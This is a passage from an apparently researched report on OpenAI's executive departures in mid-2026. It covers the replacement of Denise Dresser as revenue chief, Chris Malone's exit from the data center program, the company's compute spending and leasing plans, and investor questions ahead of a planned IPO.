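It is harder to say how much of this was her work. Revenue from business customers rose 32 percent in July alone, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, and Friar and Taylor credited the company's products for the summer's growth. Product quality affects how good a sales chief looks, and weaker products probably made Dresser look worse in the spring, when Anthropic was taking the lead. But big enterprises accounted for much of the July increase, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, and OpenAI had hired her to win them over.

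From April she did this while also covering for Lightcap and Simo. Forlini (2026) reports in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* that she oversaw a commercial organization of roughly 1,200 people. A former employee told Forlini that Dresser worked around the clock, sometimes phoned a colleague late at night on weekends, and pushed for reliable, detailed sales reports. Another source said she was "always on the road" and met prospective clients "almost like the most senior salesperson". OpenAI may have needed this to win large accounts, but it left her less time for the operating work she had inherited from Lightcap.

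OpenAI also made Dresser one of its public faces. Not long before she left, she was the main presenter at a company event on enterprise AI, where she interviewed Altman on stage. She often spoke to reporters about how businesses used OpenAI's tools. OpenAI would have had little reason to give her such a public role if it had planned her removal for months, so the decision probably came late.

### The announcement of 13 August

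OpenAI announced Rajic's appointment and Dresser's exit in a single post. The headline mentioned only Rajic, and Dresser first appears in the third paragraph. OpenAI (2026) credited her with building the sales team, strengthening relationships with major customers and laying "the commercial foundation" of the business. It said she would leave "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period working with the business team to support customers. Greg Brockman, the only OpenAI executive quoted besides Rajic, said she had "worked tirelessly".

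Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave OpenAI in the coming weeks". In a longer extract published by Outlook Business, she said she was proud of how the team had "shown up for our customers and one another" and would be cheering it on. Neither she nor OpenAI gave a reason for her departure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief*.

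According to press reports, Dresser spent eight or nine months at OpenAI. The company had announced her appointment eight months earlier, but she seems to have started work in early January, so her time there was closer to seven months. She worked first under Lightcap and then under Simo. Brockman took over the revenue organization in early July, according to Forlini, and replaced her about five weeks later.

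### Whether Dresser chose to leave

On 14 August Axios cited an unnamed source who saw the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The source did not single out Dresser or say what she had failed to do. Axios had written in its first report on her exit that she "helped the company catch up to the competition" and that Rajic's job was to speed up growth.

The two judgments can be reconciled. Dresser beat OpenAI's own plan for enterprise revenue, but another source told Axios that Brockman wanted to overtake Anthropic among business customers, and OpenAI was still behind by Ramp's count. Someone who judged her by that goal could call her results disappointing. The anonymous remarks do not show whether OpenAI pushed her out, since the company could have been pleased to lose her even if she chose to resign.

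The Information reported that Brockman told Dresser in a phone call that her time at the company was ending, and its account describes the decision as his. *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) qualifies Dresser's version with the words "or so she said on LinkedIn" and adds that Forlini's sources suggest OpenAI decided to let her go. Forlini's own profile of Rajic is more cautious. It says people wondered what had happened to Dresser, who did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

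The timing also suggests that Brockman initiated Dresser's departure. Rajic must have agreed to join before 13 August, so OpenAI was recruiting a successor while Dresser still held the post. She could have told Brockman privately that she wanted to leave before he started looking, but nobody has reported this. Leaving before the end of her first year may also have cost her substantial pay, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). That would be a reason for her to stay, although departing executives often negotiate a settlement and the terms of hers are unknown.

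OpenAI probably made the decision to replace Dresser. Her statement could still be accurate, because an executive who learns that her employer wants someone else may resign rather than wait to be dismissed. It is less certain that poor performance was the reason. Brockman had just taken over the sales organization from Simo, who had helped choose Dresser, and he may simply have wanted to pick his own revenue chief.

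### Dali Rajic and his sales method

Rajic, who was 53, had spent most of the previous 14 years leading sales at software companies. He was born in Yugoslavia, in what is now Croatia, grew up in Germany and moved to the United States at 16. In 2012 Jyoti Bansal hired him to lead sales at AppDynamics, which made software for monitoring the performance of other software. Rajic became chief revenue officer and helped present the company to investors before its planned IPO in January 2017. Just before the shares were due to start trading, Cisco agreed to buy AppDynamics for $3.7 billion.

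He moved to Zscaler in 2019 and to Wiz in 2024, both of which sell security for companies' cloud systems. He was president and chief operating officer of Wiz when Google completed its $32 billion purchase of the company in March 2026. This experience suited OpenAI, which wanted to sell more of its models to businesses as protection against hacking. OpenAI had expanded Daybreak, its main cybersecurity program, three days before it announced his appointment.

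Josh Kushner, an OpenAI investor and the founder of the investment firm Thrive, introduced Rajic to the company, and Brockman decided to hire him. A source with ties to Anthropic called the hire a "coup". Bansal told Forlini, "If OpenAI is behind on enterprise, he is definitely the guy".

Former colleagues describe Rajic as blunt, disciplined and convinced that selling is more a science than an art. He follows a method called MEDDPICC, which three people at the software company PTC created in 1996. One of them, John McMahon, later worked with Rajic at another company, BMC Software. The letters stand for eight things that a salesperson should find out about a possible deal:

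| Element | What the salesperson has to find out |
|---|---|
| Metrics | What measurable gain the customer expects |
| Economic buyer | Who can approve the spending |
| Decision criteria | How the customer will compare its options |
| Decision process | Which people and steps lead to a decision |
| Paper process | Which contracts and reviews come before a signature |
| Identify pain | What problem makes the customer want to buy |
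| Champion | Who inside the company will argue for the purchase |
| Competition | Which alternatives could win instead |

Managers use the answers to judge whether a deal is likely to close and to forecast revenue. For example, a deal with an enthusiastic champion but no known economic buyer should count for less than one in which the executive with the budget has already agreed. Rajic measures salespeople in a similar way. To predict within a few months which new hires will succeed, he tracks early signs such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations each has arranged. A former colleague said that those who fall short are moved out of the business without hesitation.

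Predictable sales matter to a company preparing an IPO because public investors punish companies that miss their forecasts. OpenAI wrote that Rajic would build a "revenue operating system", and Brockman said that he would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution". Both phrases mean that sales teams everywhere should follow the same steps and report the same numbers. Dresser had also wanted more detailed reporting, so the change of direction may have been smaller than the announcement implied. This method can help predict when a customer will sign, but OpenAI's income from customers who pay by use depends on how much their staff use its products afterwards.

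In the same post, OpenAI announced a "strategic partnership" with Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build its sales teams. RPT advises founders and boards on sales strategy, according to its website, and recruits sales leaders. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI was rebuilding its sales operation, reasoning that a company satisfied with its salespeople would not bring in outsiders to build its teams. That is a fair reading of the appointment and the partnership together, although OpenAI would have needed to recruit salespeople anyway because its number of business customers had doubled in a year.

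Rajic started in the week of 24 August. Current and former sales staff had already told Forlini that years of constant change had exhausted them, and Rajic's readiness to remove weak performers quickly was unlikely to give them more stability. One source wondered whether Rajic would still be at OpenAI in 12 or 18 months.

### Kaylin Voss's resignation

About a week after the announcement, Kaylin Voss, OpenAI's vice president of sales in the Americas, also resigned, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. She had been at OpenAI for five months and was returning to Salesforce, where she had been chief revenue officer of Slack. Dresser, her former boss, had also come to OpenAI from Salesforce.

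Voss had described her plans to Fortune a month earlier. Her team was dividing its customers into groups such as retail, manufacturing and telecommunications, and working to show them what they gained from AI. She may have left because Dresser did, or because a new chief with a strict method would probably have changed her plans. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, had left in June, so with Dresser and Voss, three of the most senior people responsible for selling to businesses had left or announced their exits within three months.

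### Fortune's count of senior women

On the day of the announcement, Hinchliffe counted Dresser among four women whom OpenAI had hired into its top commercial posts over roughly two years. The others were Simo, Friar and Kate Rouch, the former chief marketing officer. Only Friar was still in her original role. Simo and Rouch had given up theirs because of illness, and Simo remained an adviser.

Hinchliffe added that the successors were all men, although some of Simo's duties had gone to Friar. Four people are too few to show that OpenAI treated women differently, and several senior men left in the same months. Hinchliffe was concerned that women could no longer count on being present for the company's most important business decisions. The women she named as rising leaders, Ashley Alexander and Joy Jiao, were a level below the top. Alexander ran consumer products in areas such as health,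 and Brockman promoted Jiao to head of life sciences in the week he replaced Dresser.

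## Chris Malone's departure from the data center program, 25 August

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in the week of 17 August 2026, days after the company named a successor to Denise Dresser. OpenAI had been changing how it obtained compute since the previous year, and by August three other executives were sharing the work he had done. Malone did not work in sales, so Greg Brockman's wish for a new commercial team does not explain his exit.

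### An engineer of power and cooling

Malone spent most of his career working on cooling and power for computers. He worked on cooling business servers at Hewlett-Packard from 1997 to 2007, according to The Org's *Chris Malone*, then spent about 12 years at Google and nearly five at Meta. He was a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank, at both companies. His work included designing data centers, their power supply and their hardware, and he has a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to IT之家's *在职约17个月：曝OpenAI数据中心负责人马隆已离职* (2026).

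Malone joined OpenAI in March 2025 and stayed about 17 months. Engineers measure an AI data center's size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes. The head of a data center program first needs land where a utility can deliver that much electricity, then permits, a grid connection and a construction company. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so cooling has to grow with the power supply. If any part is late, the company may have paid for chips it cannot switch on.

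Malone's job was getting harder in 2026. OpenAI advertised for a head of power trading in August, which The Next Web took as a sign that running data centers now mainly meant securing electricity. Local opposition was also growing. Gizmodo's *Head of Data Centers at OpenAI Reportedly Quits* cites a poll in which 75 percent of Americans opposed data center development in their area, and Altman told Time magazine that "people hate data centers", according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo's writer joked that he would have been tempted to leave too, but nobody has reported that the opposition influenced Malone.

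### The reorganization under Sachin Katti

In November 2025 OpenAI hired Sachin Katti, the chief technology and AI officer of the chipmaker Intel, who had spent much of his career in academia. Brockman wrote that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure", according to Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). This role overlapped with Malone's from the start.

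OpenAI divided its infrastructure staff into three groups in March 2026. One designed data centers, another negotiated with cloud providers and chip companies, and a third managed the facilities OpenAI was already using, The Information reported at the time. The groups' leaders had reported to Brockman, and Katti now took charge of them, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

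It is less clear when Malone himself changed managers. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, suggests that he began reporting to Katti, a vice president, only weeks before he left. He had previously reported to the company's president.

Several of Malone's colleagues left before he did. Keith Heyde, the director of physical infrastructure and a strong supporter of OpenAI owning its data centers, left before the March changes. Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, who had helped launch Stargate, left in April. All three planned to join Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms (1)* (2026).

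By late August, his work belonged to three people, whose roles Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*, and TechRadar both describe:

| Person | Work at OpenAI in August 2026 | Earlier employer |
|---|---|---|
| Uday Ruddarraju | Chief technology officer for compute; leads the data center team | xAI |
| Brent Mayo | Construction and delivery of data centers | xAI |
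| Spas Lazarov | Data center engineering | Apple |

TechRadar counts a fourth person, an unnamed chief technology officer for computing capacity. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) later confirmed that this was Ruddarraju. OpenAI had promoted him in July, a year after he arrived from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he had worked on training a model with 100,000 chips at once.

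Lazarov's job was the closest to Malone's specialty, so OpenAI had someone to run data center engineering when Malone left. Unlike with Dresser, it did not need to search for a successor.

### The exit and OpenAI's statement

The Wall Street Journal first reported Malone's departure on Monday 24 August, citing anonymous sources, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bloomberg the same day, according to The Next Web. CNBC published a report with a statement from the company on 25 August, US time.

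OpenAI said in its statement that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure staff to keep up with the size and speed of its plans. It added that it had a strong and deeply experienced data center team, clear leadership and the technical expertise to carry out those plans. In the Chinese translation that IT之家 printed, the statement did not name Malone or thank him, though OpenAI had praised Dresser less than two weeks earlier. The difference might mean that the parting was cool, or it might only reflect that companies say less about a department head than about a chief revenue officer.

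Outlook Business quotes the statement with "Earlier this year" instead of "recently". Malone left after about five months under the new structure if OpenAI meant the March reorganization, or within weeks if it meant Ruddarraju's promotion in July.

Neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his departure, and he did not answer a message from Bloomberg. The most likely explanation is that the job he had accepted no longer existed. He had a new manager, other people were doing parts of his work, and OpenAI had put someone else in charge of its newest data center projects. He may have resigned because of this, or OpenAI may have told him it no longer needed him. The Next Web also suggests that people often leave such demanding projects once they have earned their shares, but it has no evidence that Malone did.

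The Next Web considered Malone's exit more dangerous than a change of sales chief, arguing that a data center program depends on personal relationships with utilities, planners and builders that take years to replace. This is true of the program as a whole, but Malone's background was in engineering. OpenAI had probably lost more of those relationships in April, when it lost Hoeschele and Hemani, who worked on partnerships and business development.

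### Why OpenAI gave up owning its data centers

When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they planned to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American infrastructure over four years. OpenAI wanted to own data centers so it would depend less on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It needed lenders to finance the construction, but they refused to take the risk on a company that had never made a profit, according to The Deep Dive.

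GMT8 Press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026) cites a second obstacle, the difficulty of running a joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle, and says OpenAI had abandoned the plan by the end of 2025. Malone had joined to build data centers, and within a year OpenAI had decided to rent most of its capacity from companies that already had them.

OpenAI signed agreements with suppliers including Amazon and Google. In March 2026 it dropped an expansion of its main Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Katti said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere and had more than half a dozen sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin. He also acknowledged that lenders were "very conservative" because they feared a boom followed by a bust.

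Katti also made a practical argument for flexibility. Construction runs on "a three-year cycle", he said, "but our needs are changing every three months". A company that orders a building today has to guess which chips it will want in it three years later. Renting eases this problem because a large cloud provider can offer space it began building earlier, or give unwanted space to another customer, but it doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to construct the building.

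OpenAI continued to build some data centers. In July 2026 it announced one in Georgia that would cost more than $30 billion and draw 3.2 gigawatts. The first few hundred megawatts were due in 2028 and construction would last until 2032, according to 信報's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元*. Katti oversaw the project, the first that OpenAI had designed and led itself.

In August the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also reviving plans to lease entire facilities, and that "other leaders are heading that effort". OpenAI had already turned away from building by March, when it chose to rent servers from cloud providers, though The Next Web described the August plan as a pivot from building to leasing. Leasing a whole facility gives a company more control than renting servers, because it can usually choose the equipment and decide how to run it. The August plan was thus a partial return to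 the kind of work that Malone knew well, but OpenAI gave it to others. This makes it harder to argue that he left only because his skills had become less useful.

### Building, leasing and renting compared

The three options differ mainly in who pays first and who loses money if demand falls. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary:

| Option | Who pays for construction | What OpenAI controls | Main risk to OpenAI |
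|---|---|---|---|
| Build and own | OpenAI and its lenders | Site, design and equipment | It pays years before the site opens, and keeps the building if demand falls |
| Lease a whole facility | A developer | Equipment and daily operation | It owes rent for years, even if it needs less space |
| Rent cloud capacity | The cloud provider | Its own software and models | It relies on suppliers that may also be competitors |

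Published figures allow a rough comparison between the costs of building and renting. Stargate's original price of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts comes to $50 billion per gigawatt. The best example of renting is OpenAI's agreements with Oracle, which Bernstein, a research firm, estimates are worth about $300 billion (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). They cover up to 6 gigawatts, most of it still under development (观点网, 2026, *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足*). That is also about $50 billion per gigawatt.

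At either price, the 3.2 gigawatts planned for the Georgia site would cost $160 billion. If OpenAI built the site, the company and its lenders would have to find most of that money before the site was fully running. If it rented the capacity for five to eight years, the usual contract length according to Bernstein, it would pay between $20 billion and $32 billion a year. Those payments would be due only as the capacity came into service. OpenAI would own nothing when the contract ended, whereas if it had built the site it would still have the land, the grid connection and some aging chips.

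The comparison has two weaknesses. The $300 billion and the 6 gigawatts come from different sources, and if the money buys less than 6 gigawatts, renting costs more than $50 billion per gigawatt. The rental price also probably includes electricity and staff, which an owner would pay for separately.

OpenAI's budget for Georgia is much lower, at a little over $9 billion per gigawatt. It almost certainly leaves out the chips, which account for most of the cost of an AI data center. Comparing the $30 billion directly with the Oracle contracts would wrongly suggest that building is five times cheaper.

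Leasing and renting move much of the risk to other companies, some of which have invested in OpenAI. On 17 August Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of its chips, guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia might have to pay if OpenAI could not. The project also involves SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank. Oracle has said that power for a single AI data center could expose it to a $7 billion guarantee.

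Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler thinks these contracts pose little near-term danger to the largest cloud providers. He is more concerned about smaller, specialist suppliers that borrow at high rates and need customers to keep renting. One of them, CoreWeave, has an agreement with OpenAI for up to $22.4 billion, but that figure does not guarantee CoreWeave any income.

Another disadvantage of renting is that OpenAI now pays two competitors, Amazon and Google, for computers to run its AI services. Both sell AI services to the same companies that OpenAI wants as customers.

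### How much OpenAI planned to spend

Articles about Malone's exit give different totals for OpenAI's spending on compute. The figures come from different dates, and they do not all cover the same years:

| Amount | Period | When it became public | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | About eight years, to 2033 | 2025 | Altman's commitment to build 30 gigawatts |
| About $600 billion | To 2030 | February 2026 | OpenAI's target for all compute spending |
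| About $750 billion | To 2030 | July 2026 | The forecast after new cloud contracts |
| $856 billion | To 2030 | September 2026 | Compute spending in a July investor presentation |
| $614 billion | To 2030 | November 2026 | Bernstein's estimate from disclosed contracts |

Altman gave the first figure when OpenAI's building plans were at their peak. It equals about $47 billion per gigawatt, so it probably included the chips. A Reuters source gave the second on 20 February 2026, while OpenAI was raising money and preparing for its IPO, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026).

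Much of the fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from the shorter period. Spread evenly over eight years, Altman's figure is $175 billion a year. If the later target covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it is $120 billion a year, a little under a third less.

It soon began to raise them again. On 22 July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the forecast had risen to about $750 billion because of new deals with cloud providers, such as OpenAI's contract with Amazon, now worth $138 billion over eight years. Chinese coverage dated the increase to 9 September, seven weeks later. Even with the larger budget, OpenAI considered itself very short of compute.

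The spending also caused tension between Altman and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). Friar had to explain these commitments to future shareholders, while Altman wanted to secure as much capacity as he could.

The highest forecast for the period to 2030, $856 billion, appears in a presentation that OpenAI gave investors in July and that Stan (2026) described in September in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It is unclear why this forecast exceeds the Journal's figure from the same month by more than $100 billion. The presentation may count costs besides cloud contracts, such as the Georgia site, or OpenAI may have revised its forecast again. Over five years, $856 billion is $171 billion a year, almost the rate Altman promised in 2025.

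Bernstein's estimate is lower because it includes only agreements the companies have disclosed and assumes all of them go ahead on schedule. It also stops in 2030, a year before Bernstein expects annual payments under those agreements to peak at $184 billion.

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would leave roughly $800 billion of the July forecast for the next four years, an average of $200 billion a year. Malone left while OpenAI was planning this much larger program, so his exit is not a sign that it was giving up on data centers. The greater uncertainty was whether OpenAI could afford them. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) that by late 2026 the company was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in the year, well above its forecasts.

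## Investors and the planned IPO

On Wednesday 19 August, in the week Chris Malone left, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing quickly. Five days earlier, she and Greg Brockman had briefed shareholders on a strong July. On the evening of 19 August, The Wall Street Journal published OpenAI's second-quarter results, which were much weaker.

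### The timetable as it stood in August

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June in a notice of four sentences and some legal wording, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it had not chosen a date for the IPO and that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. The notice is short partly because US law restricts how companies promote shares before registering them. Rule 135, which OpenAI cited, lets a company announce a planned offering if it gives only the basic facts.

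Anthropic had filed for an IPO on 1 June, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was close to listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) shows that OpenAI had the lowest valuation of the three, at $852 billion.

By July OpenAI had reportedly put off its IPO until 2027. Star-Telegram's *OpenAI loses another C-suite executive ahead of IPO* attributes the delay to fading market enthusiasm and competition from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*, the company had signaled that it might wait to get a higher price. On 14 August Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, also expected the IPO in 2027. Forlini wrote that the IPO could value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, at least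 17 percent above the March valuation.

Friar played down the IPO to staff. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that she called it "a milestone, another fundraise" and told them not to think of it as the finish. She said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility, and told employees not to worry if Anthropic went public first. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the March funding would last about two years at the rate OpenAI was using cash in 2026.

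### Why departures matter to buyers of shares

Investors in OpenAI are paying mostly for future profits. OpenAI's managers know far more about those profits than they do, so investors look for clues in the managers' actions.

Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn gradually, often over four years. An executive who quits early gives up the shares not yet earned, which could be very valuable just before an IPO. According to *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026), Kevin McCormick, the founder of the startup SignAudit.AI, called the exits a huge danger signal for this reason. He thought that Denise Dresser had probably given up a generous package, and that this was bad news for OpenAI unless her next employer made up the loss.

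OpenAI probably replaced Dresser, so her exit reveals little about what she thought the shares were worth. McCormick assumes that she chose to leave. Brad Lightcap does seem to have left by choice, but after eight years he had probably earned most of his shares, and he may have recently sold some of them. Weiss Ratings' *OpenAI’s Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO* raises the more practical concern that employee share sales had already weakened long-serving staff's financial reasons to stay, so buyers needed to know how OpenAI planned to keep its remaining leaders and who would succeed them.

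Executives also have to sell the IPO to fund managers. In the weeks before a listing, they give a series of presentations called a road show and answer questions about forecasts and strategy. Earlier in 2026 Peers, in *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera*, doubted that Friar and Sam Altman could credibly do this together. The Information had reported that Friar was concerned about whether OpenAI was ready to go public and could pay for its server commitments, and that Altman had excluded her from some key meetings. Peers thought she might lose her job. In August she was still finance chief and was briefing the shareholders herself. She had been chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, when it went public, experience that became more valuable to OpenAI after Fidji Simo resigned.

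### What OpenAI would have to disclose

Opalesque's *What OpenAI's executive exits mean for the largest tech listing in history* (2026) argued that the prospectus would have to answer a "leadership continuity question". A prospectus is the part of the registration statement that a company gives to buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets its contents mainly in a rulebook called Regulation S-K, which covers managers in some detail:

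| Subject | What the company has to publish | Possible relevance to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive officers | Names, ages, posts and five years of work history | Buyers could see how recently each person took the job |
| Other important employees | Similar details for people such as sales managers or scientists, if the business relies heavily on them | Some leaders below the top level |
| Pay | The chief executive, the finance chief, the three other best-paid executives, and up to two who left those posts during the year | Possibly Lightcap, Simo or Dresser |
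| Contracts | Agreements with directors and with the executives whose pay it publishes | Retention and severance terms |
| Risk factors | The main reasons the investment could go badly | Dependence on Altman, Brockman or senior researchers |
| Ownership | Shares held by directors, leading executives and anyone with more than 5 percent | How much the leaders could gain or lose |

If OpenAI published a prospectus in 2027, it would normally include executive pay for 2026, so the public might learn what one or two of the departed executives earned. The risk section may be less informative, because almost every technology company warns that it depends on key people. The SEC tells companies to put risks that could apply to any business under a separate heading at the end of that section. A specific account of the 2026 departures would be more useful to investors than the usual warning.

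None of this was public in August, because the draft was confidential. A company that files this way must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the road show, so buyers would have a few weeks to judge a management team that had changed several times in a year.

A public company must also file a notice called Form 8-K within four business days if its chief executive, president, finance chief, chief accounting officer or chief operating officer leaves the post. The same applies to any other executive whose pay it had to publish in its last annual disclosure. The rule did not bind OpenAI. If it had, it would clearly have covered Lightcap's move in April, because he gave up the post of chief operating officer, even though he stayed at the company. Whether it would have covered Dresser's exit is less clear. She joined in December 2025, so the rule would have applied only if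 her pay for that year, including any shares granted when she was hired, was among the highest. Malone, Chloé Bakalar and Johannes Heidecke were almost certainly too junior to be covered.

Form 8-K also does not require a company to explain why an executive left. If OpenAI had been public, it would have had to give dates sooner, but it could still have said only that Lightcap was moving to special projects.

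If OpenAI had been a public company, another rule, Regulation FD, would have applied to the shareholder meeting on 14 August. It generally bars a public company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless it tells everyone else at the same time or the shareholders agree to keep it secret. As a private company, OpenAI could describe its July sales to shareholders in private, and the public learned about them from an attendee.

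### The shareholder meeting of 14 August

Friar and Brockman met the shareholders the day after OpenAI announced Dresser's replacement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had scheduled the meeting before that week's departures. One sentence in 乐天's article could mean that Friar said the management changes had been arranged in advance, which would be strong evidence that the replacement was planned. The sentence is more likely a garbled report that the meeting had been scheduled in advance.

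Annualized revenue had reached $40 billion. It rose 20 percent from June to July, and revenue from business customers rose 32 percent. Advertising accounted for close to $1 billion of the total, or about 2.5 percent, six months after OpenAI began testing it. Friar also mentioned price cuts and said the newest model was 54 percent more efficient at agentic coding tasks. Brockman thanked Dresser, praised her successor, Dali Rajic, and dismissed the idea that Chinese open-source models were cheaper. Friar and Brockman declined to discuss the date of the IPO, citing the confidential filing, though Friar told employees the following Wednesday which year to expect it.

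The Next Web described $40 billion as roughly double the figure of a year earlier. 智东西, relaying Bloomberg, compared it with just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. The second comparison is better because Friar had also given $20 billion as the figure for 2025. On that basis, OpenAI doubled its annualized revenue in about seven months.

The two growth rates also give a rough estimate of consumer revenue growth. Friar said that revenue from businesses had just overtaken revenue from consumers. If each supplied half of the $40 billion at the end of July, businesses had supplied about $15 billion in June and consumers about $18 billion. On that assumption, consumer revenue grew by roughly 10 percent in the month, and businesses accounted for almost three-quarters of the total increase.

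### What one month's growth can show

No one at the meeting is reported to have predicted that revenue would keep growing by 20 percent a month, which would multiply it almost ninefold in a year, to more than $350 billion. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work on 9 July, so the month included the first burst of spending on them. Some customers may have been trying them out, and those who pay by use can cut back quickly.

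There is some evidence that the growth continued. On 19 August Friar showed employees slides on which annualized revenue was up 35 percent since the start of the quarter and annualized business revenue was up 50 percent, according to 中新经纬's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026). If the slides used the same starting point as the July figures, revenue rose by about another 12 percent in the first weeks of August. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue also matched the rate announced for July, which suggests that the July figure was not greatly inflated.

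On 29 July Friar told staff that July's annualized revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, Quartz reported, citing CNBC. The comparison means very little if taken literally, because an annualized figure covers 12 months and a quarter covers three. She may have been comparing how much annualized revenue OpenAI had added in each period.

Brockman confirmed the July growth rates in a CNBC interview on 17 August, according to *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧，总裁“灭火”* (杨宸, 2026). Another article by 杨宸 reports that Friar repeated them at a Goldman Sachs conference. Both executives were citing the company's own numbers, so neither statement is independent confirmation.

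The July figures also predate the departures of Lightcap, Dresser and Malone, so they cannot show whether OpenAI would manage well without them. Large sales take a long time to close, so any damage from losing Dresser would probably not have appeared before late 2026.

### The second quarter

The Wall Street Journal's figures for April to June came from unnamed people familiar with what OpenAI had told investors, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* explains. The table sets them beside Anthropic's:

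| Company and quarter, 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first quarter | $5.7 billion | Loss of $9.3 billion |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | Loss of $12.3 billion |
| Anthropic, second quarter | About $11.6 billion | Small adjusted profit |

OpenAI's revenue rose by $1 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while its loss rose by $3 billion. It lost $1.63 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and $1.84 in the second. Its revenue for the half-year was close to the $13 billion it made in all of 2025, and its loss of $21.6 billion was close to the full-year gap between revenue and spending in 2025.

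Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly sales for the first time. Its revenue more than doubled in three months, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), while OpenAI's grew by 18 percent. Their profits are harder to compare, because Anthropic's figure was adjusted and OpenAI's may not be. Annualized revenue at the end of July was $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, though Axios warned that the companies might not measure it the same way, and Fortune gave a similar warning about earlier figures.

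Both companies were still growing extremely fast by ordinary standards. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. But OpenAI's share fell from about two-thirds to 38 percent.

A valuation of $852 billion is 32 times OpenAI's annual revenue at the second quarter's pace ($26.8 billion), but 21 times at July's pace ($40 billion). The July figure makes the company look much less expensive, so management had a strong reason to draw shareholders' attention to it.

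OpenAI had faced questions about its forecasts since the spring. In a late-April interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), Friar rejected concerns that the company was missing internal targets. She said it was beating its plan "at the highest level", but that a young business was "not perfectly forecastable" on every measure. Private investors who expect to hold their shares for years may accept that uncertainty more readily than public investors.

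### Who was worried

Much of the coverage in August described investors as worried without naming any. TechCentral.ie, for example, reported unrest among investors in its headline, but the remarks in its article come from unnamed industry observers, critics and former employees. The people whose views can be traced, at least to a description, fall into different groups:

| Who | Known to hold OpenAI shares? | Reported view |
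|---|---|---|
| An unnamed investor (乐天, relaying CNBC) | Probably | Dresser's exit surprised OpenAI's backers, who saw the turmoil as part of its fast-moving culture |
| Some unnamed financial backers (中新经纬, relaying CNBC) | Yes | The departures could mean instability at the top |
| Some unnamed shareholders (The Wall Street Journal) | Yes | Second-quarter growth was disappointing |
| Sam Lessin, Slow Ventures | Unclear | OpenAI "probably can stay private" |
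| Kevin McCormick, SignAudit.AI | No | The exits were a huge danger signal |
| Opalesque and Weiss Ratings | No | Buyers needed answers about who would lead the company |

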